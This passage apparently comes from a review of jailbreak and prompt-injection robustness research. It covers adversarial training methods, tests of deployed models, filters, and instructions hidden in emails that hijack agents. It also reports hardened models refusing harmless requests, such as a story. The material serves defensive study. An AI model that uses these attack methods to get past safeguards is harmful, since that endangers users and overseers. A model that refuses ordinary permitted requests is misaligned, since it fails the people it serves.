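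GCG succeeded 5.9% of the time against the hardened model and about 30% of the time against the two Llama 2 chat models, the next most robust. The hardened model also did best against the version of GCG that searches for one suffix that works on many requests, and against suffixes transferred from other models. It improved less against attacks unlike those in its training, such as the prompt-rewriting attack PAIR. On MT-Bench, which rates conversations out of ten, it scored 6.0, compared with 6.5 for a similar chat model. Mazeika and colleagues took this as a sign that the training had preserved general performance.

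A later test was much less favourable. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) wrote 40 harmless requests as direct commands, the style of the harmful requests in the training data. The model trained with R2D2 answered only 42.5% of them and even refused to tell a story. It was more willing to answer both harmless and harmful requests when they were phrased as polite questions, so it had partly learned to recognise a style of sentence.

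Standard tests had hidden this problem because many of them don't use the chat format that the model is deployed with. A developer could therefore measure safety in one format, where the model often refuses, and usefulness in another, where it rarely does.

### Training on altered embeddings

Xhonneux and colleagues looked for cheaper training attacks. A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Text can't change by a tiny amount, but these numbers can, so an attacker with access to them can follow the gradient as PGD does with pixels. Their first method, CAT, trains on

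$$\min_\theta\ -\mathbb{E}\left[\log f_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)-\log f_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)\right]-\mathbb{E}\left[\log f_\theta(y_u\mid x_u)\right].$$

Here x is a harmful request, y is a refusal, ŷ is a harmful answer, and δ is the small, bounded change to the embeddings that makes ŷ most likely. The function f_θ gives the probability of an answer. The last term uses ordinary conversations, with requests x_u and answers y_u. Xhonneux and colleagues also capped the first two terms, because otherwise training could push the model into refusing everything. A second method, CAPO, needs no ordinary conversations. It measures probabilities relative to those of the original model, which helps keep the trained model's behaviour close to the original's.

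Each training attack takes ten gradient steps. Xhonneux and colleagues calculate that their training run needs at least 299 times fewer passes through the model than R2D2. They count 2,000 training steps for R2D2, but Mazeika and colleagues report 500. Using 500 would by itself lower the reduction to about 75-fold, which is still large.

This training is not guaranteed to protect against suffix attacks. These attacks add 20 new tokens to a prompt instead of slightly changing the existing ones, so they fall outside the set of attacks used in training. In practice, the protection carried over quite well. The table gives attack success rates on 40 harmful requests, so each request counts for 2.5 percentage points. AutoDAN uses a genetic algorithm to evolve readable prompts.

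| Model | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | Harmless requests answered | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 75% | 60% | 87.5% | 100% | 7.28 |
| Zephyr-7B, embedding training | 5% | 0% | 10% | 99% | 5.51 |
| Zephyr-7B, R2D2 | 0% | 0% | 60% | 42.5% | 5.74 |
| Mistral-7B | 87.5% | 65% | 90% | 100% | 6.74 |
| Mistral-7B, CAT | 17.5% | 0% | 77.5% | 100% | 5.81 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 25% | 12.5% | 40% | 97.5% | 8.14 |
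| Phi-3-Mini, CAT | 5% | 2.5% | 40% | 65% | 7.39 |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAPO | 0% | 0% | 0% | 90% | 7.53 |

Embedding training greatly reduced GCG's success on every model, but its protection against PAIR ranged from complete to none. (The figure for R2D2 under PAIR is 60% in the paper's table but 40% in its text.) After CAPO training, an attack that fills the prompt with examples of compliance still succeeded against Phi-3-Mini 17.5% of the time, down from 85%.

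The attacks used in training do seem to cause the improvement. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained another model, Gemma-2B, with the CAPO objective but no attacks, GCG's success fell by only 2.5 points, compared with 62.5 points when they used a single attack step per example.

Xhonneux and colleagues understate the loss of usefulness when they call it small. Zephyr's MT-Bench score fell by 1.77 points, to below that of R2D2's model. Their method also makes models refuse harmless questions, though less often than R2D2 does. When they gave the models 5,700 exam questions in chat format, the original Zephyr refused none, their hardened version refused 217 and R2D2's model refused 308. Phi-3-Mini trained with CAT also refused about a third of the 40 harmless requests.

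The results are weaker evidence about universal jailbreaks, because Xhonneux and colleagues fitted GCG to each request separately and its search may have missed stronger suffixes. An attacker who has the weights and can alter the embeddings without limit can still break all of these models, so they can still produce harmful answers.

### Training in hidden layers

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, moved the attack further into the network. If f is the part of the network before a chosen layer and g the part after it, their objective is

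$$\min_\theta\ \sum_i\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big).$$

The attacker changes the hidden state f(x_i) instead of the input. Some of the resulting states could never arise from a real input. Casper and colleagues see this as an advantage, because a developer can train against failures without first finding a prompt or image that causes them.

Tests of hidden-layer adversarial training covered three kinds of model. In the ImageNet test, a hardened ResNet-50 faced 18 kinds of alteration that its training had left out. Hidden-layer training gave better combinations of ordinary and robust accuracy than training on altered pixels. Pixel training made most saved versions of the network more vulnerable to the new attacks than before. On adversarial texts written by people, a classifier that detects descriptions of injuries did only about 1% better with hidden-layer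 training than with embedding training.

Experiments on Llama-2-7B-Chat tested adversarial training of the hidden layers and of the embeddings against unwanted text and trojans, phrases planted in the training data that later trigger bad behaviour. Hidden-layer training made the model forget the planted phrases in some cases, but under some settings both methods made it respond to them more strongly. A developer who can't test for a hidden weakness therefore can't assume that general adversarial training will reduce it.

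These results are only indirect evidence about jailbreaks, because the perturbations raised the model's loss in general rather than steering the model towards a harmful answer. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) describes a later version that aims the perturbations at particular harmful behaviours, which is closer to what a jailbreak does.

### Developments in 2025 and 2026

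Researchers have since tried to combine the low compute requirements of embedding attacks with the realism of text attacks. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes MixAT, a 2025 method that adds some token-based attacks to embedding training and takes about as long as CAT or CAPO. MixAT's reported gains suggest that training on embedding attacks alone does not protect models against some text attacks, as the PAIR results on Mistral-7B and Phi-3-Mini had already indicated.

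The same paper cites a 2025 result that, in theory and in experiments, the length of suffix a model could resist grew with the square of the length used in training. If training on 10-token suffixes protected against 100-token ones, for example, training on 20 tokens would protect against 400. Training on suffixes would then take much less computation, since short ones are easier to find. The result does not cover attacks in ordinary language or suffixes moved to another part of the prompt, which defeated many of Howe and colleagues' adversarially trained text classifiers.

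*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation of why small changes to embeddings during training can protect against altered text. It analyses a simplified linear model that learns from examples in its prompt, and derives an extra penalty that improves the training. The proof covers only this linear model, so it doesn't guarantee the same protection in a chatbot. Making text attacks during training also still takes a lot of computation, according to *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026).

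Hardened chat models also need to be tested against attacks built on other hardened models, which is a stricter test of transfer. Awad and colleagues' hardened image classifiers did worst against attacks of this kind, and an attacker could likewise use a hardened open chat model as a surrogate. Xhonneux and colleagues trained all their models to give the same one-sentence refusal, using the same set of harmful requests. If this kind of training makes models more alike, a suffix that jailbreaks one might also jailbreak the others.

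## Tests of deployed language models

A commercial chatbot consists of a model and the software around it. The developer may also filter prompts and answers, reserve some features for vetted customers and ban accounts that misuse the service. Tests of deployed systems can cover all these measures, and they cover far larger models than the controlled experiments did. Their drawback is that almost everything differs between products.

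Most of the evidence comes from red-teaming, in which people or programs attack a system to find its weaknesses before someone hostile does.

### Universal jailbreaks in every system tested

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* summarizes two years of official tests on leading models (UK government, 2025). The institute studied more than 30 systems and found a universal jailbreak in every one whose safeguards it tested. The jailbroken systems gave forbidden information about as accurately as similar models with no safeguards.

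Some systems have become much harder to jailbreak. The institute compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for the earlier system and over 7 hours for the later one, about 40 times as long. The two jailbreaks worked about equally well.

The comparison probably exaggerates the improvement. In the first test, the expert found and exploited a weakness that was already public, so the 10 minutes don't include the time someone else spent discovering it. In the second, the expert had to invent a new attack. If somebody published that attack, the next person could use it within minutes, at least until the developer fixed the weakness.

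Progress has also been uneven. Basic jailbreaks that anyone can find still worked on some recent systems, while others took specialists many hours to break. Protection was usually weaker outside biology, even within a single system. The institute suggests that developers can block a subject more easily when it has few harmless uses, and some filters cover only one subject. Open-weight models have improved least, because anyone who downloads one can easily remove its refusals and switch off its filters, and the developer can't patch the copy.

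In July 2026, FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, reported a similar spread in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. It ran the same automated attacks on four leading models and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak for each. For Grok 4.5, the estimate was $24 for a jailbreak that worked for cyberattacks and $58 for one that worked in every area tested. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it was less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with its tools would cost more than $14,000.

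These prices are for an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, skilled attackers found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. Even $14,000 is not much for a criminal group or a government, although a search that costs that much might find nothing.

### Filters around the model

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are separate language models that learn from a written set of rules which content to block. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), participants in a bug-bounty programme looked for one technique that would draw out detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The classifiers were fine-tuned copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and guarded that same model. The paper concludes that they defended against universal jailbreaks through an estimated 4,720 hours of attempts. The estimate relies partly on participants' own reports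 of their time and has a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417 hours.

Hours from a crowd are not comparable with the UK institute's seven hours of expert time, because many participants may have tried the same things and some may not have been attacking at all. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which tests later filters, counts requests from people only if the filters refused more than 5% of their requests. This excludes people who seemed to be using the programme for something else.

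Testers also disagree about what makes a jailbreak universal. FAR.AI requires success on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one area. *Constitutional Classifiers++* requires detailed answers to all eight of its target questions, and counts an answer if it scores at least half as high as the answer from a model without safeguards. The UK institute looks for accuracy close to that of an unguarded model. An attack that worked perfectly on seven of eight questions and failed on the eighth would be universal under FAR.AI's rule but not under that of *Constitutional Classifiers++*, so whether testers report that nobody found a universal jailbreak depends heavily on their definition.

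Anthropic continues to sell its strongest model in two forms, Fable and Mythos (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable is open to everyone and has strict filters for cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos is only for vetted users and has looser filters. Both have the same weights, so size and training can't explain any difference between them.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous version, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, gives some idea of how much the filters do. Mythos 5.1 wrote working exploits for known flaws in the Firefox browser in 245 of 250 trials. Three outside companies then attacked Fable 5.1 with its filters on:

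- Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests. It got no complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone and found no universal jailbreak.
- 10a Labs ran over 6,700 prompts and obtained nothing that an attacker could use as a weapon.
- Gray Swan's automated attacker tried to extract answers to 200 harmful or borderline questions and got useful information on two, both borderline.

The Firefox trials and the outside tests used different tasks, so subtracting one result from the other would be meaningless. But if a model can write exploits almost every time yet produces none under attack, its safeguards are very probably stopping it.

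Despite the filters, testers in four of Trajectory Labs' sessions ended up with a working exploit, with a second, less capable model supplying the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well without Fable's help, but the testers' results don't settle whether they could. FAR.AI notes that attackers can try another system when one refuses them, so a well-defended model protects the public less while poorly defended models of similar ability are available.

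Filters also block legitimate work. Anthropic deliberately sets them to stop some harmless requests as a "safety margin", and made that margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, though the filters still barred work in virology and toxicology. Developers may therefore not keep the most robust setting for long, and a test run in July may not describe the same system in September.

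### Agents attacked through what they read

An AI agent uses tools such as a browser or an email account to carry out tasks. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, hoping it will follow them instead of the user's. These attacks can be universal in practice, because one email sent to a thousand inboxes may hijack every agent that summarises it.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a public competition that Gray Swan held in March and April 2025, with sponsorship from the UK institute and several large developers. Nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to make agents break their rules in 44 simulated workplaces. The agents ran on 22 leading models. Over 62,000 attempts succeeded, and attackers got every model to engage in every forbidden behaviour. Instructions hidden in outside material succeeded in 27.1%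 of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat.

The organisers then chose 4,700 successful attacks and tried them on 19 models. The models broke their rules on 20% to 60% of the behaviours with one attempt per behaviour, and most did so on nearly all of them with ten attempts. The attacks also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not been in the competition. Because the organisers selected attacks that already worked, these rates are much higher than a typical attempt would achieve.

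Attacks that worked against the more robust models tended to work against the weaker ones too. Models from the same developer also shared weaknesses, which agrees with Angell and colleagues' finding that jailbreaks transfer better between similar models. Most attacks were specific to one task and one model, but some could be reused by changing only the request. One such template worked on 58%, 50% and 45% of behaviours for three Gemini models, and on 33% for each of Command-R and Llama 3.3 70B.

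### Known attacks and trained attackers

The leading models of 2026 resist known prompt injections far better than earlier models. Gray Swan's newer benchmark covers 37 scenarios with 1,804 attacks that were chosen because they transferred well between models. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a Gray Swan benchmark. Fable 5.1 has since improved on Fable 5. With 15 attempts, an attacker had a 1.0% chance of success against Fable 5.1. Among other companies' models, the lowest figure was 9.2%, for Gemini 3.7 Flash, and most were between 24% and 53%.

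Models that a competition has targeted usually do worse on the resulting benchmark because the attacks suit their particular weaknesses. Anthropic leaves these models out of the comparison, so the scores measure how well a new model resists attacks transferred from other models.

An attacker that learns does much better than one that doesn't. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios and gave it 200 attempts at each. It ran the tests with and without Anthropic's prompt-injection probes, which check material from a tool before the model acts on it. All the models in the table reasoned before acting.

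| Model | Known attacks, 15 attempts | Trained attacker, each attempt | With probes, each attempt | Scenarios broken despite probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 1.0% | 56.87% | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Fable 5 | 6.5% | 86.87% | 34.09% | 39 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | 4.8% | 90.93% | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |

Anthropic calls this test highly permissive, which is fair because a real attacker seldom knows the exact task in advance, and 200 attempts might attract attention. But attackers who adapt have also broken many published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, so a low attack success rate on a fixed list of attacks is poor evidence of safety.

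All the successful attacks counted in Fable 5.1's figure came through an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The system passes a request to Opus 4.8 when Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filter flags it, which happened to about 64% of requests in the test. By these figures, attacks succeeded almost nine times out of ten against Opus 4.8 and never in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

That is encouraging for Fable 5.1, but the two groups of requests differ because the filter decides which model answers each one. The attacker may also have been better prepared for the older model. Gray Swan trained an earlier version of the attacker against previous Claude models and then ran it unchanged on the new ones, so the test measures transfer as well as adaptation. The weakness is still real for users whichever model answers, since a filter meant to prevent one kind of misuse sent requests to a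 model that was easier to hijack.

The same thing happened in a browser test with attacks built on Opus 4.7. Without the extra safeguards, 29 of 1,100 attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded. Older models handled only about 16% of the attempts, but 21 of the 29 successes came through them. On the benchmark of known attacks, passing requests to an older model made no measurable difference.

### What caused the improvement

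The clearest evidence is for filters, because testers can switch them off without changing anything else. In the coding test, the probes cut the success rate per attempt against Fable 5.1 by more than three quarters, but the number of scenarios the attacker could break fell only from 38 to 36. The probes made attacks take many more attempts but removed hardly any of the vulnerabilities. In the browser test, where Anthropic combined the probes with a second filter that checks the agent's actions, no attack on Fable 5.1 succeeded.

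Safety training has a less consistent record. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious cybersecurity requests much more reliably than its predecessor, but also wrongly refused more requests. Without the filters, Mythos 5.1 gave unwanted answers to harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. It refused 85.7% of harmful computer-use tasks, while Opus 5 refused 93.8%. Fable 5.1, with its filters, was about as hard to break as Fable 5 in Anthropic's automated cybersecurity test, so trained refusals can weaken a little without making the whole system easier to attack.

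Adversarial training may explain some of the progress on known attacks. Developers helped fund the 2025 competition, and its results would make obvious training material. But none of these tests compares two versions of the same model, one trained on attacks and one not, so the size of the effect is unknown. The evidence on what adversarial training does for chat models comes from experiments on small open models.

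In the 2025 competition, reasoning before acting helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly and o3-mini hardly at all. The 2026 results are more favourable. Against the trained attacker, Sonnet 5 failed in 19.47% of attempts with reasoning and 40.30% without it, and none of its requests went to an older model. Reasoning also cut Opus 5's failure rate from 3.57% to 0.18% when the agents worked through a graphical screen, but Opus 5 did slightly worse with reasoning in the coding test. Earlier comparisons of this kind are unreliable because Gray Swan discovered that some runs labelled as having no reasoning had used it.

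Account monitoring is the hardest safeguard to judge because none of the success rates above measures its effect. A developer can ban someone who sends hundreds of suspicious requests, which would stop many of the searches described here long before they succeeded. Monitoring is least effective against someone who copies a working jailbreak, because they don't need to search. The UK AI Security Institute attributes the progress it saw to safety training, real-time monitoring of conversations and faster repair of known jailbreaks, but it doesn't estimate how much each contributed.

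### Why these tests cannot isolate size

The competition gives the most direct comparison of robustness with general ability. Models that scored higher on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, withstood attacks slightly better, but GPQA scores accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). With only about 20 models, a relationship this weak is compatible with anything from no benefit to a fairly strong one.

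According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, GPT-4.5 is about ten times as large as GPT-4o but was not correspondingly more robust. o3-mini and o4-mini differed a lot in robustness even though they are about equally capable. The UK institute concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort companies put into them.

The effect of a model's size is hard to separate from the effect of the company's effort to protect it. A company has more reason to protect its most capable model, as Anthropic did when it gave Fable 5 a wider safety margin, so larger models could look more robust even if size had no effect. Larger models could also look less robust, since a very capable model may communicate in ways that a weaker monitoring model can't follow. New models also usually have new training data and new filters in addition to any change in size, which companies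 often keep secret.

Fable and Mythos share their weights but differ in their filters, so comparing them can show the effect of filters but not of model size. To test the effect of size, a developer would have to train several sizes of one model with the same data and the same safety training, put identical filters around them or none, and give each to attackers who can adapt. Howe and colleagues ran a similar experiment with small models, but nobody has published one on models as large as those that companies sell.

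### When testers find nothing

A test without a successful attack puts a limit on how often such attacks work. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest success rate that the test can't confidently exclude:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

In the browser test, all 1,100 attempts failed against Fable 5.1 with its full safeguards, but the true success rate could still be about 0.27%. At that rate, an attack emailed to a thousand agents would hijack two or three of them. One attempt succeeded against Fable 5 in the same test.

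Even this limit overstates the strength of the defense. The formula assumes that the attempts are a fair sample of what an attacker would do, but a real attacker abandons methods that fail and keeps using any that work. The attempts were also not independent, because the 1,100 consisted of ten tries at each of 110 scenarios. Failed attempts, however many, can't show that a model would resist an attack the testers didn't think of, and FAR.AI deliberately left some attacks out of its own test.

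Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with new filters, because it expected attackers to try hard to get at the model's abilities. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, the company had also done extensive red-teaming. A hacker soon claimed to have jailbroken the model, but Anthropic said this was not a real jailbreak. By the end of the month, a jailbreak technique had led the US government to impose export controls. Poireault (2026) reported on 1 July, in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, that the model had returned with a filter that blocked this technique in over 99% of cases.

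That figure covers only one known technique. FAR.AI failed to break Fable 5 with a large range of automatically combined attacks, which is better evidence that the model had become hard to jailbreak.

In September, Anthropic wrote that it had found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5 or Fable 5.1. "Critical" is the highest of five levels on Anthropic's own scale, which is based on how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack and how easy it is to find. A jailbreak that works on many tasks but takes an expert months to discover would score low on ease of discovery until the expert published it.
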